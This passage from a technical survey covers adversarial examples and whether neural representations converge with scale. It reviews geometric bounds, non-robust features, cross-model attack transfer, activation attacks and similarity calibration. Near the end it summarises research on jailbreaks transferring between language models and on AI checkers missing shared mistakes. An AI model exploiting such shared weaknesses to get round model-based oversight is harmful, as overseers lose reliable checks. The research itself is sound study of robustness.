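Other explanations hold that attacks are hard to avoid in high dimensions even when the errors lie among the data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a simple artificial dataset of concentric spheres and proved a bound, for any model, that links the error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, errors are furthest from everything else when they form a single round cap. If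 the cap covers 1% of the sphere, a typical point is about 0.04 away from it. If it covers one millionth, the distance is about 0.09, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand therefore only roughly doubles the size of the change an attacker needs. If real images behaved this way, the fall in ordinary error as models grow would bring little robustness.

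Real images probably do not behave in this way. The proofs need data that are spread fairly evenly through the space. One theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, applies even to perfect classifiers, provided that the class takes up less than half of the space according to the classifier. It states that a change of length $\epsilon$ is enough to fool the classifier (unless it is already wrong) with a probability of at least

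$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. For a class spread evenly over all possible images, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 works on at least 99% of inputs.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, checked this assumption by estimating the volume of a box that contains all the pictures of one class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the volume was about $e^{-0.8n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in a picture. That makes $U$ at least $10^{1067}$, so the formula gives an enormous negative number and the theorem is uninformative. At 96 by 96 pixels the exponent was $-2.91n$, so the assumption is even further from holding for larger pictures.

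The same study nevertheless found that larger pictures are easier to attack, by one measure. It trained 192 networks on pictures between 64 and 400 pixels wide, using four architectures and three datasets, with and without defences. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of pictures was about six times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for photographs of food, and over twenty times smaller for AI-generated images. But this measure averages over all the values in a picture, and the larger pictures have 39 times as many. For the food photographs, the total length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the networks' architecture.

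*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the results for spheres as a warning and says they probably do not explain practical attacks by themselves. That seems right, because Pal and colleagues have shown that robust classifiers can exist if each class is confined to a small enough region and the regions are far enough apart. Explanations based on high dimensionality also rely on features of the input space that are the same for every network, so they cannot explain why some networks are much more robust than others.

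### How much of the space a network's concepts fill

Salvatore and colleagues therefore study a property of the network itself, its perceptual manifold. This is the set of all images that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Despite the name, the set need not be a smooth surface.

To draw each sample, they start from fresh noise and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most increases the log of the probability the network assigns to the class, clipping values to between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million samples per class. The procedure failed for two combinations of network and class. They also left out networks whose gradients hide useful directions, because sampling from those would have taken far more computation.

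Besides the participation ratio, they used a measure of dimension based only on each sample's two nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $d$, the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first for a share $\mu^{-d}$ of the samples. The second neighbour is therefore at least 10% further away than the first for 39% of samples in ten dimensions, but for fewer than one in ten thousand in a hundred dimensions. In high dimensions, an accurate estimate would need an impossible number of samples. With fewer, the method underestimates the dimension, so the larger values are lower bounds.

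| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of bedrooms and similar scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
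| CLIP, prompts for those scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

A standard ResNet-50, an image classifier, gave over 130,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the result is not limited to small images. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, but this is not true of the noise-like samples from the standard networks. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary overlap hardly more with those of real photographs than random directions would.

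The comparison between the first two rows matters most for the sceptical view. Similarity scores are computed on inputs like those in the first row, and nearly all of the set in the second row lies outside that group.

The separation is especially clear in CLIP. The search required about twice the similarity that photographs usually reach with a simple prompt, so the set it sampled probably contains no ordinary photographs. Random letters gave a matching result, so the dimension does not indicate whether the model has a concept that fits the prompt. CLIP may recognise bedrooms well and share its arrangement of them with many other models, but the images it rates most bedroom-like look like noise to a person.

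### From high dimension to short distances

The toy model that Salvatore and colleagues use to link dimension to attacks rests on a simple formula. For an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ with its centre at a random point in a space of $D$ dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

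where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The sixths arise because the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ of the directions, so all of the difference in those directions remains. In the other $d$ directions the random image is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first $R$ of this.

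With $D = 3{,}072$ and the paper's radii, which are spread evenly between 6 and 30, $R$ is about 19.3. The squared distance is then about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid, 262 for a 1,500-dimensional one and 11 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The paper gives about 50 for the last case. The formula underestimates it because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and an ellipsoid with many short radii leaves more of the space uncovered.

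The formula fits real networks less well. The most robust networks have a dimension of about 250, for which it gives a squared distance of 470, or a distance of nearly 22. Attacks within the 8/255 limit have a length of at most 1.7 for pictures of this size, yet they still fool these networks on many pictures. The attacks therefore have some cause other than the classes filling the space as the model ellipsoid does.

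Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances in real networks by recording how far the sampler had to move each noise image. The squared distance was close to zero for the classes with the highest dimension and about 600 for those with the lowest. When the sampler started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter and the classes ranked in much the same order. This is evidence that the results for noise carry over to photographs.

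### What the 18 networks can show

The 18 networks in which lower dimension went with higher robust accuracy are CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, and robust ImageNet models show a similar trend. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples still looked like noise. In one with 71%, it was 133 for dogs, 140 for horses and 80 for deer, and the samples for these classes were recognisable as the right animals. A network can therefore become fairly robust while its concepts still fill more than a thousand dimensions, which counts against the idea that its concepts must first come close to the dimension of human concepts.

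These networks differ in how their developers trained them, and often in architecture and data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger network trained in the same way would have smaller class regions. It also doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training makes networks resist small changes, and the lower dimension could be a by-product. A better test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and measure whether attacks became harder.

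The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test pictures, but robust ones are usually only 60–70% confident about those they classify correctly. A 90% threshold is therefore stricter for a robust network than for a standard one. Since a stricter threshold always gives a smaller set, some of the difference between the networks may reflect how confident they tend to be.

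The starting noise is a more serious problem. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 found for the standard network. That network is so easy to fool that the noise passes the threshold with hardly any change, so the samples keep its dimension. If the sampler started from plain coloured squares and changed them as little, the samples would vary in far fewer directions, and the same network would seem to have much narrower concepts. With a robust network, the sampler has to make larger changes, which give the samples more structure. Some of the correlation between dimension and robustness therefore comes from the method, because both depend on how much the sampler has to change the noise.

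High dimension doesn't make a network vulnerable on its own either. In the example of the two classifiers, the inputs that $f$ classifies as dogs with high confidence are all those on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a set with the full dimension of the space. The corresponding set for the classifier that uses only $s$ also has full dimension, yet it takes a change ten times as large to change that classifier's output.

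The human side of the comparison has a similar difficulty, because a person still recognises a cat under faint noise. The images a person would accept as cats therefore include a small box around every cat photograph, and each box has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio barely reflects these dimensions because it gives little weight to directions with small variance. If photographs varied equally in ten directions, adding noise with as much total variance as the photographs themselves would raise the ratio from 10 to only about 40. People and networks thus probably differ in how far their concepts extend in most directions, not in the number of directions.

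### Evidence on larger networks

Two of the same researchers had earlier measured the dimension of class regions by another method. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training picture from outside the target class and let it change only along $d$ random directions. They then searched for a change that made the network at least 50% confident in the target class. If $d^*$ is the smallest number of directions for which the search reliably works, the dimension of the class region is about $D - d^*$, because two flat surfaces in a $D$-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions.

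The result for standard CIFAR-10 networks was again above 3,000 out of 3,072. The search started from real pictures, and the choice of picture made no noticeable difference, so the very high dimension of the classes is not simply due to starting from noise.

However, networks that coped better with random noise and common types of image damage had class regions of higher dimension, as did networks trained on more data. Random damage is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, and the two studies define dimension differently, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to treat low dimension as a general sign of a robust network.

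Fort and colleagues also report a different participation ratio for the photographs themselves, about 260 for one CIFAR-10 class. At that value, the most robust networks would already match the photographs. But they also found that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, which means the ratio can't exceed $98/0.9^2$, or about 121. The figure of 260 seems to be an error or the result of a different calculation, and the later value of 10 is more plausible.

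Their experiment on width bears more directly on scale. They trained versions of one type of network with narrower or wider layers and found that the class regions of the wider networks had a higher dimension. If excess dimension makes attacks easy, this is the opposite of what should happen on the hopeful view. But they tested only that type of network on small pictures and did not compare the networks' representations, so the experiment can't show whether the representations converged as the dimension of the class regions rose.

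The sceptical view does not easily explain why attacks transfer. If the weak directions of two networks were unrelated, they would almost always be nearly perpendicular, because random directions in thousands of dimensions usually are. With 3,071 unused numbers, an attack that brings $f$ to its boundary would typically move the score of $g$ by no more than about 0.03, when a change of 1 is needed. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations that fooled a second network trained on different data. Something must therefore push separately trained networks toward the same weak directions.

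## The view that convergence makes weaknesses common to many models

On the pessimistic view, convergence makes separately trained networks share weaknesses as well as abilities, because they learn the same patterns from their data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Using these patterns improves accuracy, so better learners should find more of them, and networks that find the same ones should fail under the same attacks.

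Networks seem to share more weaknesses than chance would produce. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online post, points out that a second network often gives an adversarial example the same wrong label as the first, which would be odd if each network's errors came only from its own training. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the overlap between two networks that read the handwritten digits of MNIST. For a typical picture, there were 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which a change of length 5 fooled one network, and about 25 of these also fooled the other. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, there were 15 such directions, and only 2 transferred.

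They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. When they moved a picture in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was about 0.32 away from the first. An attack slightly stronger than needed to fool the first network will therefore usually fool the second too.

But Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so the overlap on real data needs an explanation.

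### Fragile patterns that predict the label

The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

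$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is a robust feature if this remains true after the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. An invented example of this kind shows why different learners might settle on the same non-robust feature. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, a coarse one that varies a lot and a fine one that varies little, and an attacker may make a change of length 0.2.

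| | Coarse number | Fine number |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the two classes | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy if used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness before the attack | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under the attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The most accurate classifier weights each number by its class average divided by its variance, so the coarse number gets a weight of 1 and the fine number gets a weight of $0.1/0.05^2 = 40$. This classifier is 98.7% accurate on ordinary pictures but 9% accurate under attack. Under attack, a classifier that used only the coarse number would fall from 84% to 79% accuracy.

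Any method that finds the most accurate classifier will arrive at these weights (or a multiple of them), whatever its starting point, so an attack on one such classifier will work on all of them. The data determine the weak directions here, whereas in the earlier example of two classifiers that agree on all their data, those directions were accidents of the initial weights and could be unrelated. If real photographs are like this, learning more about the data does not remove the weakness, because the fine number does predict the label.

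### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such features with an experiment in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a set of labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new class and made a small adversarial change that led the network to assign the picture to that class. A picture of a cat might still look like a cat to a person, but the network would label it a deer.
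3. They gave the altered picture the new label, so that to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, for example assigning every cat to the deer class and every deer to the dog class. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

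| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more striking because everything a person can see in that training set is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible content would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning something from the small changes that also helps to classify unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the changes had a length of 0.5, which shifts a typical pixel value by about two of the 256 brightness steps.

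To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. They then measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled normally trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the fixed-rule pictures were also fooled more often. We would expect this if an attack transfers because both networks use the same non-robust features, although five designs is a small sample.

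They also made training pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that the data are part of the cause of adversarial vulnerability. Later tests found less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, and one network trained on such pictures had a robust accuracy of about 12% under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual perturbation limit.

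### What else could explain the result

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019, along with the authors' replies. Several comments proposed other ways the new network could have learned from mislabelled pictures.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the small changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to them. But the attack raises it slightly in every picture with the new label "cat" and lowers it in every picture with the new label "dog", and a network could learn from that difference. Goh estimated that robust features accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version.

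Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this could happen but replied that the fixed-rule version guards against it. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, the feature is about −0.9 in the pictures labelled "cat", so the traces are far too weak to overcome the visible content. This seems a good answer, but it means the 43.7% is better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figures from the random version.

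Another worry is that the second network was just copying the first. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify test pictures correctly from unaltered training pictures that are all mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues attributed this to the features that led to the wrong labels. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on that error will also learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. They argued that their own experiment works in the same way. Copying the first network's features could help on unaltered pictures only if those features were useful there. The result also held when the two networks had different designs.

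The formal definition of a non-robust feature is easier to criticize. The earlier classifier $f(s,z) = s + 10\,u\cdot z$ counts as a useful, non-robust feature because its score predicts the label perfectly and a small change to the input can reverse it. But its useful information all comes from the robust number $s$, while $z$ makes it fragile and predicts nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raised this kind of case, in which a robust feature is combined with useless noise. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows it, but argued that their experiment rules it out, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network could learn nothing from the changes that would help it on real pictures.

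### Attacks that use no shared pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, challenged the wider claim by producing adversarial examples that do not seem to contain any useful features. He looked for changes to pictures that fooled one network but did not fool ten others trained in the same way from different starting points. He then tested the altered pictures on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with them.

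| Changes within the 8/255 limit | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a fresh network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on real pictures after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

So almost every picture can be altered in a way that fools one network and practically no other. These weaknesses, which are like those in the sceptical view, exist alongside the shared ones. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that the result strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, because the changes that did not transfer also taught the new network nothing useful.

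That reply is fair, but Nakkiran's figures also weaken one of their supporting arguments. They said that networks trained on the fixed-rule pictures learned the non-robust features better than the visible content. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard attacks at 8/255, the new network labelled 23.7% of real pictures correctly and gave 40.4% the label it had learned to associate with their visible content. With changes of $L_2$ length up to 2.5, the two figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. So whether a network learns the non-robust features or the visible content better depends on the kind of attack.

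Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black squares from all-white ones. The pixels had a little noise, and 10% of the pictures had wrong labels. A simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But after the network had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. Better training methods could remove weaknesses like this one, but not those that come from useful patterns in the data.

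### Do the same features help other kinds of learner?

All these experiments used supervised classifiers, which learn from labels. The models in the debate about convergence include many that learn in other ways, so Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features would help those models too. They took pictures that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network, and used them to train four kinds of model:

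- a supervised classifier
- a contrastive model, which learns to match different versions of one picture
- a masked-image model, which fills in missing patches
- a diffusion model, which restores noisy pictures

They then added a simple readout to each and measured its accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with natural pictures.

On CIFAR-10, every method reached at least 79% of normal accuracy with robust features, but the worst method reached only 31% with non-robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave 65% of normal accuracy in supervised learning but less than 15% in contrastive and diffusion learning. Non-robust features extracted from the other three kinds of model also transferred poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

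Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Networks trained by all four methods still perform well on ordinary pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some architectures might be unable to learn the features that cause adversarial examples. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective matters more than the architecture, which is a serious problem for a strong version of the pessimistic view. Huh and colleagues expect even models with different objectives to converge if they are large and general enough, but these results suggest that models with different objectives can agree about ordinary pictures and still have largely separate weaknesses. However, Li and colleagues used small networks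 and did not test whether the separation persists in larger ones.

A low transfer rate may also mean that the attack was poor at finding the weaknesses two networks share. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made attacks against several versions of a ResNet-50, some of them adversarially trained. They then used these attacks, with changes of up to 16/255, to try to make other networks assign 1,000 ImageNet pictures to a particular wrong class. The columns below show how often this worked for each $L_2$ limit used to train the ResNet-50.

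| Network receiving the attack | No adversarial training | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The attacks in every column were tested on the same networks, so CLIP had this weakness even though attacks made against a standard ResNet-50 almost never exposed it. CLIP is also trained with a different objective, so models on both sides of the divide that Li and colleagues describe share at least some weaknesses. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that two networks have separate weaknesses, just as a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust.

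Springer and colleagues also made attacks that targeted a picture's whole representation instead of its class. They altered a picture so that one network represented it like a different picture, then checked whether a second network did too. These changes transferred poorly from standard networks and much better from slightly robust ones. An attack made on a standard network can thus push another network toward the wrong class without changing that network's representation in the same way, perhaps because the two networks share only a few easily changed features.

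Their explanation is that the features of a slightly robust network overlap with those of every standard network they tested, but any two standard networks may have much less in common. With more adversarial training, the network stops using many of the fragile features that standard networks rely on, and attacks built on it work less well against most of them. If this is right, the claim that all good learners find the same non-robust features is too strong. Each standard network seems to combine some shared fragile features with others of its own.

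### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

An attacker with access to a network's internal workings could change its activations directly instead of changing the picture. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved that the two kinds of attack can transfer very differently. Consider a network with representation $\varphi(x)$ and readout $w$, so that its output is $w \cdot \varphi(x)$. A second network mixes the neurons by a reversible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its readout to compensate:

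$$\tilde{\varphi}(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w$$

The two adjustments cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both.

Now suppose an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation itself. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which is generally different. In the simplest case, the second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. If the first network's output depends only on its first neuron, an attack that changes only the first neuron will have no effect on the second network, whose output depends only on its second neuron.

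For a typical case, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of a given length on the first network points along $w$, and its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. It averages zero, so the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the opposite way as to harm it. The average absolute value of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ for a representation with $H$ dimensions. With 512 dimensions, this is 0.035, and the probability that $|R|$ reaches 0.2 is less than one in ten thousand.

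A rotation does not change CKA, so these two networks would have a CKA of 1. A high CKA is therefore not enough for attacks on activations to transfer, because the networks' coordinates must also match.

The result for input attacks assumes that the networks compute the same function on every input, including altered pictures. So it does not show that models which converge on ordinary inputs come to share input attacks.

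Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, each to about 95% accuracy. They took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single change, either to the pictures or to the networks' activations, that would make the networks assign all 20 to a chosen wrong class. They attacked one, three, five or seven networks at once and tested the change on other networks. Changes to the pictures worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well, but changes to the activations worked far less well on the other networks. Changes to first-layer activations sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking more networks at once made no clear difference.

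The contrast supports the theorem, but the test provides less evidence about small perturbations. The limits on how much the attack could change each number ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, even the lowest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255, and the highest allowed the attack to replace the picture entirely. A change that large might transfer simply because it makes the picture look like the other class.

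Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. They trained copies of one model further on different data, and attacks on activations transferred consistently between the resulting variants. The variants had a CKA above 0.99, and the same input produced activations pointing in nearly the same direction in both models, with an average cosine above 0.9. Such attacks mostly failed between independently developed models. Some of these independent pairs also had a CKA as high as 0.99, but their average cosine was below 0.05. The variants' coordinates matched because they started from the same model, not because separate models had converged.

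Gupta and colleagues suggest that if representations keep converging with scale, one attack on activations might eventually work on many models, but they leave the effect of scale to future work. Such an attack would require a stricter kind of convergence than the kind measured by CKA or neighbour overlap.

### Shared mistakes in language models

There is more direct evidence on ordinary mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models to multiple-choice questions from two difficult test collections. Counting agreements would not have been enough, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. They therefore used a score that corrects for this:

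$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the rate at which two models agree, and $c_{\text{chance}}$ is the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 810 questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 3, so $c_{\text{chance}}$ is about 0.813. If both are right on 850 and choose the same wrong answer on 40, $c_{\text{observed}}$ is 0.89 and $\kappa$ is about 0.41. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

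Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

These errors were on ordinary test questions that nobody had altered to cause mistakes. They show that capable models share some faults, but not that the same attacks would work on them. Some of the shared mistakes could be errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, the better models may all choose the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions would make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes than of a weaker model's.

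*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that attacks transfer more reliably between language models whose representations are more alike. If this holds generally, similarity could help predict which models share weaknesses, but that would not show that similarity causes them. Two models may have both similar representations and similar weaknesses because their developers used much of the same text, started from the same base model or trained one on the other's answers. In that case, making the representations less alike might leave the weaknesses unchanged. A causal test would need to vary similarity while keeping the models equally capable, and Goel and colleagues describe finding a way to do that as a challenging open problem.

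Convergence could cause models to share weaknesses without making each model easier to attack. Suppose three models vote on the label of a picture, and an attack made against one of them fools it on 60 pictures out of 100. If the attack never transfers, the other two models outvote the fooled one every time. If it always transfers, the vote is wrong on all 60. The attacked model is equally weak in both cases, but in the second the other models offer no protection. Goel and colleagues have a similar concern about using AI models to check one another's work, since a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks may miss them.

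## Whether representations really converge as models grow

The three views disagree about what convergence does, but all assume it happens. Huh and colleagues made the best-known measurements, and in 2026 several groups repeated them with more data, newer models and corrections for chance. The groups mostly reproduce each other's numbers but disagree about how much similarity those numbers represent.

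### What the original study measured

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, treating a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Models that solved many tasks had higher neighbour overlap with each other than models that solved few did.

This result is more about competence than size. Only 17 of the models were vision transformers, which ranged from tiny to giant. Another 60 were ResNets of two sizes, trained on different image datasets, many of them synthetic, and the last was an untrained network. A network trained only on synthetic images may be both weak and unlike the others because of its data.

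Huh and colleagues then used the captioned Wikipedia pictures to compare vision models with three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). They computed the overlap between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. This score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, but reached only 0.16. At that score, the best-matching layers shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. They leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

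CKA gave a much less clear result, and the first attempts with it showed only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. Another measure becomes CKA as the number of neighbours grows, and on that measure the rise in similarity was clearer with fewer neighbours.

### Removing chance similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. If two layers of $d$ neurons each contain only independent random noise, their linear CKA on $n$ inputs will be about $d/(n+d)$, because some of the noise matches by chance when there are many neurons relative to inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096.

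The effect is smaller in real layers, where many neurons vary together. Shi and colleagues give a general formula for the average CKA when the inputs of one model are paired at random with those of the other:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A \, d_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the participation ratios of the two layers, the measure of effective dimension that Salvatore and colleagues applied to images. Two layers, each with a participation ratio of 50, would have a chance CKA of about 0.05. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

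The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, while two with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes with a permutation test:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the pictures and captions correctly matched, and keep the highest score, $s$.
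2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of layers and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (200 in their tests on artificial data), and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of all the scores exceed.
5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity remains 1:

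$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a pair of larger models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears. It does not disappear entirely, since a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero.

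The agreement also does not seem to extend to the distances between neighbours. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests a reason. If each input's representation is a sum of a few attributes, such as "furry" or "has wheels", two models can represent an input with the same attributes but weight them differently. A dog and a wolf share so many attributes that every good model will make them neighbours, but how close they are depends on the weights.

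### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed the global trend. The threshold for the best match among layers depends on the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which may not be the pair that is truly most similar. The method may therefore subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's score. Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models by correlating each model's size with its CKA score against vision models.

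| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

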